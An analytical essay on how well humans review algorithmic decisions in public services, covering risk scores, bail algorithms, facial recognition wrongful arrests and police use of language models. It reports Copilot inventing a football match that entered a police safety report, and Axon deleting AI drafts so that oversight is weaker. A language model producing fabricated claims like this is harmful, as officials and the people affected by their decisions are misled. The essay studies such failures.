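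The Spanish government has since announced significant updates to VioGén after scrutiny of its effectiveness, as Spain in English's *Spain overhauls 'VioGén' programme used to identify potential victims of domestic violence* (2025) reported. According to Particle's *Spain Moves to Tighten VioGén as Regions Flag Device Failures*, the regional government of Madrid asked for a full review of the risk criteria because recent victims had low ratings. Murcia's regional government wants a model that updates as circumstances change, accounts for digital abuse and does not require the woman to have gone to the police. These proposals could improve the score, but they would not give officers more time or better reasons to question it.

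### What a low override rate can show

Each override can correct at most one wrong result, so the override rate limits how many errors reviewers could have removed. The table shows this limit for a range of possible error rates, using override rates of 0.58% for Poland and 5% for Spain.

| If the software was wrong in | Polish counsellors corrected at most | Spanish police corrected at most |
|---|---|---|
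| 1% of cases | 58% of errors | all errors |
| 5% of cases | 12% of errors | all errors |
| 20% of cases | 3% of errors | 25% of errors |

The override rate doesn't show how well the Polish counsellors reviewed the software's results, because nobody knew how often the software was wrong. At the same override rate, they could have been excellent reviewers if it was wrong in one case in 200, but they would have missed at least 97% of its mistakes if it was wrong in one case in five. The number of overrides is also only an upper limit on the number of mistakes corrected, because some overrides may have replaced a right result with a wrong one.

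To find out whether staff agreed with the software or simply gave in to it, Sztandar-Sztanderska and colleagues surveyed 190 job centres in 2019, questioning one randomly chosen member of staff at each. Asked what they did when a profile seemed wrong, a third said they never or mostly did not correct it, while 58% said they always or mostly did. Some respondents may have exaggerated their independence, but even by their own account, many let through results they thought were wrong.

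However, counsellors did not always agree reluctantly. They changed fewer than 4% of profiles over the whole life of the system. If most counsellors corrected the profiles they thought were wrong, they cannot have disagreed often. They had chosen most of the answers themselves, so the result may have looked like their own assessment.

Researchers often attribute this kind of agreement to the reviewer's psychology. *How context matters* (2025), a later study of the Polish counsellors, criticises that emphasis and identifies four kinds of influence on their oversight: policy, the organisation, professionalism and the technology. An agency controls several of these. For example, it could lengthen the interview or drop the warning about changes, even if it did nothing about automation bias.

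### Wrong scores on a child-welfare hotline

Allegheny County, which includes Pittsburgh, runs a hotline for reports of child abuse and neglect. Call screeners decide whether to send someone to investigate. Since August 2016, software has shown them a score from 1 to 20 for most calls. The software uses records from child welfare, criminal justice and other public services to predict whether the authorities will remove a child from home or receive another report about the child. If the predicted risk of removal is 18 or higher, the software labels the call a "mandatory screen-in", and the screener needs a supervisor's approval to skip the investigation.

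Staff later discovered that the software was calculating part of its input wrongly. Certain database queries returned zero when they should have found something, so the calculation could omit part of a family's history. Most displayed scores were still right or close to right, but some were far off.

The fault allowed researchers to see how experienced staff reacted to wrong scores in real cases, which would have been unethical to arrange on purpose. In *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop*, De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova (2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with those shown to screeners up to December 2017. They excluded calls that the law required the county to investigate, families already under investigation and calls without a score, which left 11,802 referrals.

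The screeners took the software into account. They investigated about 45% of calls both before and after its introduction, but among calls whose correct score put them in the mandatory group, the share they investigated rose from 58% to 71%.

They also did not follow it blindly. They and their supervisors chose not to investigate 43% of the calls that carried the mandatory label by mistake, compared with 34% of all calls that carried it.

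Screeners responded more strongly when a score was too low. Among calls with a displayed score between 11 and 15, they investigated almost 60% of those that should have scored higher and about 30% of the others. Their suspicions were often justified. The county offered services after an investigation to more than half of the families whose scores had been too low, compared with 15% of the other families in that range. Even when the displayed removal score was more than 12 points too low, screeners were as likely to investigate a call that belonged in the mandatory group as when the label appeared correctly.

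They were less good at noticing scores that were too high. Outside the highest range, an inflated score made no clear difference to how they treated a call. An inflated score can send an investigator to a parent's home for no good reason.

De-Arteaga and colleagues think independent information was a key reason for the results. The screeners had heard the call and could look up the family in the county's data system, which still held the correct history. They had also learned to make these decisions before the software existed. Someone who had always worked with a score might not look as carefully.

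The software did not explain its scores. A list of inputs might have helped screeners catch the fault by showing that a parent's record was missing, but it might also have led them to think they did not need to open the record.

The study is limited because the wrong scores were not randomly assigned and the recalculated score does not establish whether a child was safe. Some details, such as who the suspected abuser was, also changed as cases developed, so the recalculation may have used information that did not exist at the time of the call. The researchers doubt that this affected the scores much.

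It is also unclear whether the overrides improved decisions overall. If every rejected correct label counted as an error, then under the earlier formula for when review helps, the screeners would have reduced errors only if about 40% of the labels were wrong. But a screener might reasonably decline to investigate a family with a correct high score, for example because a social worker had visited them the week before.

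### Bail judges and the algorithm at equal strictness

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), a study of bail decisions, gives stronger support to Green's claim that officials tend to override algorithms in the wrong cases. It examined 37,855 cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic city between October 2016 and March 2020. Software gave each defendant two scores from 1 to 6, for the risk of missing a court date and the risk of a new arrest, and recommended release or detention. The judges overrode 18% of the recommendations. They released 54% of the defendants recommended for detention and detained 12% of those recommended for release.

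The researchers compared each judge with the algorithm at the same release rate, because a judge who releases more people will usually see more missed hearings and new arrests, even if she is very good at telling who is dangerous. For a judge who released 80% of defendants, they estimated the outcomes if the court had instead released the 80% with the lowest risk scores. Any difference in outcomes then reflects which defendants the judge released rather than how many.

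The algorithm would have released some defendants whom the judge detained and, as with all detained defendants, there is no record of what they would have done if released. To deal with this, the researchers used the court's rota, which assigned judges more or less at random to defendants arrested at the same time and place. Different judges therefore saw similar groups of defendants but released different shares of them.

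Suppose one judge releases 80% of the defendants below a certain risk score, and 14% of those she releases miss court or face a new arrest. Another releases 90% of a similar group, and the figure is 15%. Extending this trend to a judge who releases everyone gives about 16%, an estimate of the rate if the algorithm released everyone below that score. The researchers repeated this for many score thresholds, using data from all the judges.

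The method depends on extending the line correctly, but several ways of doing so gave similar results. Many judges also released nearly everyone below most thresholds, so the line did not have to extend far. Without the random assignment, the researchers could have concluded only that the share of judges doing worse than the algorithm was between 0% and 98%. Those limits come from assuming that every detained defendant would have behaved well, or that every one would have behaved badly.

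In the study, 90% of judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. On average, the judges' choices raised the rate of missed hearings and new arrests by 2.4 percentage points, or 15%. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better by choosing their overrides at random. A judge with poor overall results can still be right about many individuals, so the 90% figure is not the share of overrides that were wrong.

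The other 10% of judges did better than the algorithm and made fairer decisions. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues, and for defendants who looked similar on paper, so a court could not have identified these judges by their override rates. They seem to have made better use of information that the algorithm lacked. In a survey, the more successful judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources, while the others gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less successful judges also placed too much weight on an out-of-state address. After hearing the case of a defendant arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to detain other, low-risk defendants.

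These judges had few chances to learn anything new about a defendant. They generally decided from a written report before the hearing, which usually lasted less than five minutes, and they typically asked no questions. Judges who spent longer with defendants might do better, or might just pick up more misleading impressions. The outcome measure is also imperfect, because an arrest does not prove a crime. But the law allowed these judges to consider only the risk of missed hearings and new arrests, so they could not legitimately justify their overrides by citing other goals. The results were also similar for each of these two outcomes separately.

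Public scrutiny did not seem to make judges better at using the algorithm. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) reports that, just before the vote, judges facing re-election became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Their behaviour returned to normal soon afterwards, and the rate of pretrial misconduct hardly changed.

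A recommendation can also influence a judge separately from the prediction behind it. Albright, in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, studied bail judges who received recommendations in some cases but not in others. For borderline defendants, a lenient recommendation made lenient decisions 30% to 40% more common. Albright thinks that recommendations change the consequences of a decision for the judge. For example, a judge who releases someone on the software's advice may expect less blame if that person commits a crime. Agencies could therefore test showing officials a risk score without a recommendation.

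### Fair and discriminatory advice

Even a reviewer with relevant knowledge may be unable to recognise some faults from a single case. Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues at the European Commission's Joint Research Centre studied this with 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany, who made hiring and lending decisions with recommendations from AI. Some received recommendations from a system that discriminated, and others from one programmed to be fair.

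The participants were equally likely to follow either kind of advice, so their oversight did not prevent discrimination. It may even perpetuate discrimination, according to the Commission's summary of the experiment (EU Policy Lab, 2025). Fair advice reduced gender bias in the decisions but not bias over nationality. The participants' own prejudices still affected their choices, according to the European Commission's abstract of the full report.

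Even careful participants may have been unable to detect the discrimination from a single application, as with Amsterdam's Smart Check. The decisions in the experiment also did not affect real applicants, and people might take more care with decisions that do.

The experiment gives agencies a reason to test the software and the reviewer together. Talia Gillis, a law professor at Columbia University, points out in ECGI's *Regulating for "humans-in-the-loop"* (2022) that many AI rules require a human decision-maker but require testing only of the algorithm. Gillis and two colleagues showed with a mathematical model that removing information about a protected characteristic, such as race, from an algorithm can increase disparities if its user is biased. A fairness test of the software alone would not detect that increase.

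### When overrides helped

The hotline screeners and the bail judges both disagreed with their software often, so the frequency of overrides does not explain why the screeners look better. De-Arteaga and colleagues examined whether screeners reacted to a malfunction, while Angelova and colleagues examined whether judges could predict better than software that was working normally. The screeners might also have done worse than a correct score used alone, and the judges might well have noticed if the software had lost someone's criminal record.

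An agency could therefore find that its reviewers protect people when the software breaks down but make predictions worse the rest of the time. Whether that trade-off is acceptable depends partly on how often the software fails and how quickly anyone else would notice. In Allegheny County, the fault affected scores for months, and the screeners limited the damage without knowing about the fault.

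Overrides seem most useful when the official knows a relevant fact that the software has missed. A screener can see a family history that the score left out, and a Polish counsellor can know that someone is homeless. An override is much harder to justify when the official has the same facts as the software but weighs them differently. Extra facts can also mislead an official. The bail judges who did worse than the algorithm seem to have made poor use of information that it lacked.

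An agency could record this distinction on a form that asks officials who override a result whether the data were wrong, the software lacked a relevant fact, or they weighed the same facts differently. The agency can check claims of wrong data against the records, and fix the software if the same mistake keeps appearing. To learn whether extra facts or different weights improve decisions, it would need to follow outcomes over many cases. The form should be short, and officials should complete a similar one when they accept a result, or the form will discourage overrides as the Polish software did.

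Officials who use the power to override well are hard to identify, which makes it difficult to reserve the power for them. Even with an average of about 600 cases per judge in the bail study, Angelova and colleagues found their estimates for individual judges too imprecise to say reliably who belonged to the successful 10%. They suggest teaching judges which extra facts are worth considering, such as whether a defendant can afford the bail.

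## Facial recognition matches and wrongful arrests

Allegheny County's call screeners could catch wrong scores because they had heard the call and could open the family's file. Someone checking a facial recognition match often has only the photographs that the software compared. In Detroit, several people in turn approved a match between a shoplifter and an innocent man, Robert Williams, and none of them had any other evidence against him.

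### How a search finds lookalikes

Police start with a probe image, a picture of an unknown person that is often a still from a security camera. The software finds the face and turns it into a template, a mathematical description of its features. It compares this template with those of all the photos in a database, scores each pair for similarity and lists the highest-scoring photos in order. *Expert Witness Report by Dr. Michael C King* (2023) describes these steps. King, a computer scientist who used to run biometrics research for US intelligence agencies, wrote the report for Williams's lawyers when Williams sued Detroit.

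The candidates on the list are the people in the database whose faces the software rates as most similar to the suspect's. If the suspect isn't in the database, every candidate is the wrong person. Police can set a threshold, a minimum score for appearing on the list, so that some searches return nobody. They can also search without a threshold, which the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) calls "investigation" in its *Face Recognition Vendor Test* (2021). Michigan State Police used two algorithms that each returned either 243 candidates or none. Even if the list includes the right person, up to 242 of the 243 candidates are wrong.

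With a fixed threshold, a larger database produces more false candidates, because each extra photo is another chance for a stranger to score highly. The National Physical Laboratory (2023), Britain's measurement institute, tested software used by two British police forces. Computer Weekly reported that, at one threshold, the software falsely matched one person in 6,000 against a list of 10,000 faces, or one false match per 60 million comparisons. At that rate, searching a million photos would produce a false candidate for one in 60 people who weren't in the database. Michigan's database held about 49 million photos, so a search for someone not in it would produce 0.8 false candidates on average, and more than half of such searches would produce at least one. Police could raise the threshold, but they would then miss more real matches.

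### Robert Williams, from the search to the warrant

In October 2018, a man in a baseball cap stole five watches from a Shinola shop in Detroit. In March 2019, a state police analyst cropped a still from the security video and ran it through two facial recognition algorithms and a separate FBI system. King estimates that the image had only 17 to 20 pixels between the man's eyes; the mugshots in a 2019 NIST test averaged 113.

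The results gave little reason to suspect Williams. A photo from his expired driving licence came ninth on one list, and he was not on the other. Neither algorithm returned his newer licence photo, which was also in the database, and the FBI system found no candidates. The analyst chose Williams anyway, while noting that the probe image was poor and that much of the face was hidden. She sent the still and the licence photo, but not the other candidates, to a supervisor, who approved the match four minutes later.

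The state police warned in capital letters in their report that the match was neither a positive identification nor sufficient grounds for arrest. Detroit's intelligence unit forwarded the report to the lead detective without comparing the faces.

The American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), which represented Williams, gives its account of what happened next in its *First Amended Complaint* (2023). The detective tried to show photos to shop employees, but none took part. He then arranged a photo line-up for a security contractor who had not been in the shop and had only watched the video. Another detective had told her that facial recognition had already found a match. While the lead detective stood nearby, she compared six photos with a still she had brought and picked Williams.

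In his warrant request, the detective wrote that facial recognition "came back with a hit" and that the contractor had identified Williams. He omitted that she was not an eyewitness. A sergeant who worked in timekeeping signed the request because nobody from the detective's chain of command was in the office. A prosecutor and a magistrate then approved it, though the detective had sent neither of them the video.

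| Who approved or repeated the match | What they had to go on |
|---|---|
| State police analyst | The still and 486 candidate photos |
| State police supervisor | The still and one licence photo |
| Security contractor | The video, a still from it and six photos |
| Sergeant, prosecutor and magistrate | The detective's account of the match and the line-up |

All these approvals depended on Williams's resemblance to one blurred face. The contractor's choice of Williams from the line-up added almost no evidence, though it may have looked like new evidence because a different person had made it. A line-up is meant to test an eyewitness's memory, and it works only if an innocent suspect looks no more like the culprit than the other people in it. The software had picked Williams out of millions of photos because he looked like the thief, so he was likely to stand out even though he was innocent.

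Independent evidence would have had to come from something other than Williams's face. According to the complaint, he was on his way home from work outside Detroit at the time of the theft, but the detective never checked where he had been. The police also had a number plate that they had linked to the thief at other shops, and it had no connection to Williams.

Police arrested Williams in January 2020 in front of his wife and two young daughters and held him for about 30 hours. More than three months earlier, the department had banned facial recognition searches for non-violent thefts, but it did not apply the policy to matches it already had. The prosecutor's office dropped the charges and later apologised for bringing the case, according to PBS's *Detroit police challenged over face recognition flaws*.

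### How well people check candidate lists

Picking the right face from a candidate list is hard even with good photos. White, Dunn and colleagues (2015), in *Error Rates in Users of Automatic Face Recognition Software*, tested Australian passport staff on the kind of list they checked at work. For each applicant, software searched more than a million passport photos for the most similar faces, and participants saw a list of eight. Half the lists included an older photo of the applicant. Participants had 18 seconds to pick the matching face or say it wasn't there.

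The 24 passport officers who routinely checked such lists were right 48.1% of the time, about the same as untrained students and members of the public (47.6%). Officers with more years of service did no better than those with fewer. Seven specialist examiners, who had more training and spent much more of their time comparing faces, were right 69.1% of the time. They missed as many real matches as the others but were less likely to choose the wrong face, an error that can lead to an innocent person's arrest.

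The time limit probably wasn't the main problem, since students in an earlier experiment without one also got more than half of the lists wrong. White and colleagues think the software made the task harder by finding convincing lookalikes. In an older study, people had picked the lookalikes from a much smaller collection of faces, and the error rate was 30%.

These figures do not measure the error rates of police analysts, who can take longer and may have more training. But analysts often have much worse photos, and the person they are looking for may rarely be on the list. White and colleagues suggest adding known matches to real lists to measure how staff perform at work.

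People also make mistakes when they have only one face to check. In *Passport Officers’ Errors in Face Matching* (White, Kemp and colleagues, 2014), passport officers accepted 14% of photos that did not show the person standing in front of them. *Human–Computer Interaction in Face Matching* (2018) cites laboratory error rates of up to 20% with high-quality photos, and worse performance under time pressure.

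Choosing staff by ability may help more than giving them experience. Individual scores in the 2015 passport study ranged from 20% to 85%. Another 2018 study, *Improving face identification with specialist teams*, examined how to select people for this work.

### Detroit's rules since 2024

Detroit agreed to pay Williams $300,000, according to *Facial recognition technology incorrectly flagged a man as a shoplifting suspect* (Ed White, Associated Press, 2024). The city did not admit liability, but it accepted new rules, which are included in full in the *Stipulated Order of Voluntary Dismissal with Prejudice* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, 2024). The court can enforce the agreement until June 2028.

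Detroit police may no longer arrest someone or request a warrant based only on a facial recognition match and a line-up. They need reliable evidence from another source, such as DNA or phone records. They also need independent evidence before they hold a photo line-up, and only witnesses who saw the culprit in person can view it. The officer running the line-up must not know who the suspect is, and nobody may tell the witness about the facial recognition search.

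Police may run a facial recognition search only in cases of serious violent crime or first-degree home invasion, so the watch theft would not qualify. Two examiners and a supervisor must sign off on each match, but they all judge the same resemblance, as in the EU's two-person check. Two senior officers must then approve any arrest. Their approval could be more useful because the form they sign lists the other evidence investigators have found.

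The examiner's report must include the original image and any edited version, and describe anything that makes the image less reliable. It must also give the date of the matching photo and the number and dates of any other photos of the same person in the database. Police must attach the report to a warrant request, so a magistrate in a case like Williams's would now learn that the match was to an old licence photo and that a newer one existed. The rules do not require the report to state the candidate's rank or similarity score, or whether another algorithm had left that person out, although those details would have shown how weak the match to Williams was.

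The department had 180 days to audit arrests and warrants that followed a match between February 2017 and August 2023. If it found no independent evidence in a case, it had to tell the prosecutor. It must keep logs of new searches for at least a year. Each week, it must also report to the city's Board of Police Commissioners how many searches it ran and how many produced a lead. It does not have to report how many leads pointed to the wrong person, so the board cannot tell from these figures how often examiners make mistakes.

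It is less clear whether defendants will find out about a search. Michigan Public's *It didn't make sense at all* (2024) reports that the settlement requires police and prosecutors to tell defence lawyers when they use facial recognition as evidence. The settlement itself requires the police to give their reports to the prosecutor, who was not a party to it. In its summary, the ACLU (2024) says only that prosecutors "may" pass the audit's findings to the defence. When Williams first appeared in court, his appointed lawyer did not know what Williams was accused of stealing.

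### Wrongful arrests up to late 2026

In May 2023, King knew of five wrongful arrests in the United States that followed facial recognition matches, all of Black men. By June 2026 the count was more than a dozen, according to CBS News' *Florida man blames wrongful arrest on "error-prone" AI facial recognition*. Three of the people wrongfully arrested were in Detroit, and all three were Black, according to the ACLU of Michigan's *Facial Recognition*. In each Detroit case, police had used a line-up based on a match. The true national total is probably higher, because people who never learn that police ran a search can't attribute their arrest to it.

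Angela Lipps's detention was one of the longest. Police arrested her in Tennessee in July 2025 for bank fraud in North Dakota, a state she had never visited. She could prove that she was in Tennessee when the fraud took place, but she spent more than five months in jail before a judge dismissed the charges. Vagle (2026) reports in *AI Agnotology, Cognitive Surrender, and Policing Accountability* that the software had searched billions of photos from the internet, far more than the Michigan database held. The software's manufacturer said that police must corroborate any match independently. The police admitted "a few errors", including their reliance on another agency's AI tools.

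Jacksonville officers treated candidate matches from facial recognition as sufficient grounds for arrest, according to *With wrongful arrests, Jacksonville police show how not to use facial recognition* (McConvey, 2026).

A detective in Florence, Kentucky, arrested Alain Vizcay Osorio on suspicion of cheque fraud in 2024 after a facial recognition match. Osorio alleges in his lawsuit that the detective failed to verify his identity, even though department policy treated matches only as leads. Prosecutors dropped the charges after Osorio showed that he had not been at the bank. ID Tech's *Judge Lets Wrongful-Arrest Suit Over Face Recognition Match Proceed* (2026) reports that a federal judge let the lawsuit proceed in November 2026, ruling that the constitution forbids arrests based on an "uncorroborated conclusion by AI". The judge also refused to grant the detective immunity at this stage.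 If officers risk having to pay damages themselves, they may take the need for other evidence more seriously than they took the warnings.

### Accuracy tests and the police case for leads

Police argue that a wrong candidate need not lead to a wrongful arrest, because officers use a match only as a lead. British forces run about 25,000 searches a month on some 19 million custody photos, according to the Home Office's *Summary* (2025) of tests on the software. A trained operator and an investigating officer both check a match, and officers must look for corroborating evidence before they act. If the right person is in the database, the software returns a match in more than 99% of searches. King criticises how Detroit used facial recognition but also calls it a very powerful tool, because nobody could look through 49 million photos by hand.

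The best software is very accurate with photos of reasonable quality. In NIST results from March 2025, the algorithm in eleventh place ranked the right person first in 99.93% of searches that compared webcam images with 1.6 million mugshots, according to Biometric Update's *NEC and Keyless identify high marks in NIST face biometrics benchmark*. The test set no minimum match score, so every search returned a candidate, and the figure covers only people who were in the database. The vendor IDEMIA Public Security (2026) reports that its latest algorithm made over 40% fewer errors on visa and border photos than its 2025 version. But a high score on such tests would not have made a search with the blurred Shinola image reliable.

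Tests by the National Physical Laboratory also found that the software British police use returns false candidates far more often for Black and Asian people than for white people. When the person was not in the database, the software returned a false candidate in 5.5% of searches for Black people, 4.0% for Asian people and 0.04% for white people, according to figures reported by Quinn.

The Home Office says that human checks reduce the risk of investigating the wrong person, but these checks must catch more errors when the software returns more false candidates. Wilding and Boffey report in *UK police forces lobbied to use biased facial recognition technology* that police forces successfully lobbied to keep using a biased system after complaining that a more accurate version gave them fewer potential suspects. The ICO, the UK's data protection regulator, complained in its *Statement on the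 National Physical Laboratory facial recognition technology report* (2025) that nobody had told it about the bias. The Home Office has since chosen a replacement algorithm that can run at settings with no significant demographic variation.

Police have run so many facial recognition searches that the technology has very probably helped them solve serious crimes. But the Home Office's summary of the tests does not report how many crimes it helped solve, or whether any search led to a wrongful arrest in Britain. Detroit's rules require an annual evaluation that includes the number of cases in which the technology helped. A police force could go further by recording whether independent evidence later confirmed or ruled out each lead, and publishing both totals.

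## Police reports and intelligence written with language models

Police also use large language models, whose text can mislead without containing a false statement, whereas a facial recognition match is either right or wrong, even if nobody can tell at the time. How well officers can check this text depends on what they already know. American patrol officers review drafts about encounters they took part in, but police in Birmingham asked a chatbot a question they did not know the answer to and passed on its answer.

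### From body camera to signed report

Axon Enterprise, an American company that supplies police with body cameras and software, sells a product called Draft One that writes police reports. In July 2025 EFF published an investigation of it, based on user manuals, software settings, police emails and reports. An officer who uses Draft One goes through these steps:

1. The officer's body camera records an encounter.
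2. A variant of ChatGPT turns the audio into a written account. It uses only what people said and ignores the video.
3. The software leaves placeholders in square brackets, where the officer can add observations.
4. The officer corrects the text and fills in or deletes the placeholders.
5. The officer signs a statement that Draft One generated the report and that they have reviewed it and made it consistent with their own recollection.
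6. The officer copies the text into the police records system and closes the window, and the draft disappears.

The placeholders and the signature make it a little harder to submit a draft unread, but neither tests whether the officer noticed a mistake. An officer can delete a placeholder without reading the sentence around it. Axon told the police in Frederick, Colorado, that a bug had let officers get around its safeguards against unread reports at least three times. Departments could test officers more directly by planting false sentences in drafts, much as fictional weapons are added to airport X-rays to test screeners, as long as no planted sentence ended up in a signed report.

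Officers have one big advantage as reviewers because they were at the scene and, like the call screeners in Allegheny County, have information that did not come from the software. An officer who remembers that a driver kept both hands on the wheel can strike out a sentence that suggests otherwise. But this check works best if the officer's memory is independent of the draft. Officers who read a fluent account before noting down what they remember may start to remember the event as the draft describes it, which would make automation bias even harder to detect.

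### The deleted first draft

Axon deliberately deletes the drafts that Draft One generates. At a roundtable about the product, an Axon manager explained that "the last thing we want to do is create more disclosure headaches" for police and prosecutors. Another Axon representative argued that nobody expects an officer using a word processor to save every version of a report. EFF replied that a word-processed report has one author, whereas a company's software writes part of a Draft One report.

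EFF's argument is stronger. If a report describes a "threatening gesture", a court may need to know whether the officer chose those words or the software inferred them from the audio, and it cannot examine the draft if the draft no longer exists. Axon is understandably worried that a defence lawyer could use honest corrections to make an officer look unreliable, but the officer could explain those corrections in court.

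The audit logs record that an officer requested a draft and signed the statement, but not what the software wrote or what the officer changed. Some police departments could not list their AI-written reports. The department in Lafayette, Indiana, told EFF that it had no way to search for them. The Palm Beach County Sheriff's Office in Florida requires a disclosure sentence in each of these reports, so it could search for the words "Draft One" and found more than 3,000 from about four months. Axon keeps a record of which reports used Draft One. It exported this data for Frederick's police after first telling them that no filter existed.

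California has since legislated on both problems with SB 524, which was still a bill when EFF wrote about it and passed later in 2025. The law requires police to disclose when AI wrote all or part of a report, and to keep the first draft for as long as they keep the final version. EFF pointed out that under these rules police could not lawfully use Draft One as Axon had designed it. Utah's legislature considered a disclosure measure. Prosecutors in King County, Washington, which includes Seattle, decided not to accept any police narrative written with AI.

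If police disclose that software drafted a report, a defence lawyer knows to ask about it but needs the draft to get an answer. Suppose a driver says "yeah" several times while an officer describes seeing him throw a bag out of the window. EFF asks whether the software would treat such a "yeah" as a sign of listening or as a confession. If both the draft and the final report state that the driver admitted throwing the bag, the claim came from the software and the officer left it in, but comparing the two versions does not show whether the officer agreed with it or never read it. If only the final report contains the admission, the officer added it, but it could still be true. Someone has to listen to the recording to find out what the driver meant, and even the recording may not make that clear.

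A police force that compared thousands of drafts with final reports could learn which mistakes officers often correct and which officers change nothing. But the share of text that officers edit has the same weakness as an override rate. Officers may edit heavily because the drafts are bad, because they are careful or because they dislike the style. The comparison also cannot show what both versions leave out. If the driver raised his hands and nobody mentioned it aloud, Draft One could not include it, and it will be missing from the report unless the officer adds it.

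### A football match that never took place

On 6 November 2025 Aston Villa played the Israeli club Maccabi Tel Aviv in Birmingham with no away supporters in the stadium. Three weeks earlier, Birmingham City Council's safety advisory group had decided to exclude them on the advice of West Midlands Police. In a report to the group, the police stated that Maccabi's most recent match in the UK had been against West Ham United on 9 November 2023, but the two clubs had played no such match.

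In a letter to Parliament's Home Affairs Committee on 15 January 2026, Craig Guildford, then chief constable, explained how the mistake had spread. On 5 September an intelligence manager used Microsoft Copilot, a general-purpose AI assistant, to find out when Maccabi had last played in the UK. The silver commander, who was responsible for the tactical plan, received the result by email that day and noted it in the plan. The intelligence manager repeated the result on 17 September at the first meeting of the operation's senior command. The result then went into the report dated 23 October for the safety group.

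On the day of that September meeting, an independent ethics panel asked the police how they would handle access to Copilot. An assistant chief constable answered that a policy on access and permitted uses already existed, according to minutes obtained by The JC, a Jewish newspaper in London. Karen Bradley, who chairs the Home Affairs Committee, later told the House of Commons that the police had been considering using AI but had not yet authorised it (Parallel Parliament, 2026). Both statements could be true if the police wrote the policy before approving the tool. The policy did not stop the false match from reaching the tactical plan.

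Several people could have caught the mistake. According to *Inspection of police forces' contributions to safety advisory groups* (Cooke, 2026), the silver commander wrote the October report and someone at the most senior level of the force approved it. Sir Andy Cooke, then the chief inspector of police forces in England and Wales, found that some of the material had bypassed the force's intelligence unit and that the commander responsible for intelligence had no part in preparing the report. The force's head of football policing told a parliamentary hearing that information is anything available to the police, while intelligence is information that someone has assessed (Home Affairs Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). Nobody seems to have assessed the Copilot result properly.

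The safety group was also a weak check. On 9 October its chair asked the police to explain more clearly why the fans should be excluded, and the gold commander, who was in overall charge, replied the next day. The Home Affairs Committee's *Maccabi Tel Aviv fan ban* (2026) criticises the group for not challenging the police enough, even though the events were on the public record. Cooke blamed the police more, who sent unusually many senior officers to the meetings and made their case so emphatically that the group had little choice.

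The evidence does not show that Copilot caused the ban. The group received the report with the invented match only after its decision of 16 October, though it then used the report to reconsider the question from scratch. The police relied mainly on an account of disorder in Amsterdam in November 2024, when Maccabi played Ajax. Some false claims about Amsterdam also came from an AI search, according to the committee, and the police had put some of this material in their letter of 10 October, before the decision. But they had also spoken to the Dutch police and read official Dutch reports, and they had real intelligence about tension in Birmingham.

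Cooke listed eight inaccuracies in the October report and traced only the West Ham match to Copilot. The first three rows of the table come from his list, and the last from the committee's findings.

| What the police told the safety group | What the inquiries found | How a reviewer could have noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Maccabi played West Ham in November 2023 | There was no such match | Look up past fixtures |
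| 5,000 officers policed the Amsterdam disorder | Dutch police deployed 1,200, and had mentioned 5,000 in connection with Paris | Check the force's own notes, which gave about 2,000 |
| Maccabi fans threw members of the public into a river | Someone threw one Maccabi fan into a canal | Read the Dutch reports, which the force had |
| The danger came mainly from Maccabi fans | Police also had intelligence that some local people planned to "arm themselves" | Compare the report with all the intelligence |

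Cooke concluded that confirmation bias had influenced the police, who gave too much weight to evidence that fitted their view of the fans. Officers introduced much of the distortion themselves, although at least one falsehood came from Copilot.

### How the police denied using AI

Guildford twice denied that the West Ham match had come from AI. On 1 December 2025 he told the Home Affairs Committee that it was the result of "social media scraping". On 6 January he said that his force did not use AI and that officers had found the match through Google. When Bradley asked whether he meant Google's AI function, he replied that he had been told it was just a Google search, JOE reported.

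Someone else in the force had told Cooke's inspectors that the match was "an AI hallucination" from Copilot. Guildford said he learned of this on 9 January, and he corrected his evidence three days later. The Home Affairs Committee accepted that he had not intentionally misled it, but found that people in the force had already disclosed the use of AI by 6 January. It criticised him for not looking into the matter after MPs first asked him.

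Once the police looked, they could trace the false match step by step, because it appeared in a dated email and a written plan. They could not do the same for a video call with Dutch commanders on 1 October, which they described as the tipping point in their decision to recommend a ban. An officer took handwritten notes during the call, typed them into an email eight days later and threw the notes away. Nobody recorded the call, and accounts of it differed, so Cooke could not establish exactly what the Dutch had said.

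The surviving records helped investigators but came too late to help the safety group. If the police had given a source for each claim, as intelligence agencies' rules require, a member of the group could have asked why a football result came from a chatbot.

Guildford retired in January 2026, after the Home Secretary said she had lost confidence in him. According to Vaz in *Valerie Questions Home Secretary Statement on West Midlands Police*, she had also told Parliament that he made the final decision on the police recommendation. The JC reported that Scott Green, the acting chief constable, switched off Copilot across the force until it had clearer rules.

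In August the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which investigates complaints against the police, announced that it was investigating Guildford, three other officers and a staff member. The staff member allegedly took inaccurate information from AI searches and did nothing to keep it out of briefings. Guildford allegedly failed to make sure that others had scrutinised the report. The IOPC said that disciplinary proceedings would not necessarily follow. Its investigation covers the people who approved the report as well as the most junior person involved, who ran the search.

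### Do reviewers have to redo the work?

Nobody checked the false match, although it was easy to check. *Why Public Service AI Governance Frameworks Risk Failing* (Relins and Birks, University of Leeds, 2026) argues that a more fundamental problem is that much of what general-purpose AI writes has no settled standard of correctness. The paper contrasts this with narrow AI, which developers build for one task. The developers of a face-matching system decide in advance what counts as a correct match, so they can measure how often the system is right. A summary of a witness statement has no single correct version, and it can mislead through faulty reasoning, omission or emphasis even if every fact in it is accurate.

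Relins and Birks think this undermines human review. A person who receives a risk score can add facts that the software lacked and decide what to do, but a person who receives a finished analysis has to judge the analysis itself. They can either trust it or check it for errors. To spot an error, they must already know the right answer, in which case they did not need the software, or work it out, which repeats the task the software was supposed to do for them.

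Asking the model to explain itself does not solve this, because it can produce a convincing justification that has little to do with how it reached the answer. Good prose is also weak evidence of accuracy. Relins and Birks cite experiments with 19 language models and nearly 77,000 participants, in which techniques that made the models more persuasive also made them less accurate.

This argument is too strong for claims that a reviewer can check one by one, because checking an answer often takes much less work than finding it. An officer who has never heard of Maccabi Tel Aviv can look up whether the club played West Ham on a certain date. A reviewer can also look up quotations, case numbers and document references. The argument applies only partly to Draft One, since the officer already knows much of what happened and uses the software to save typing rather than to work out the facts.

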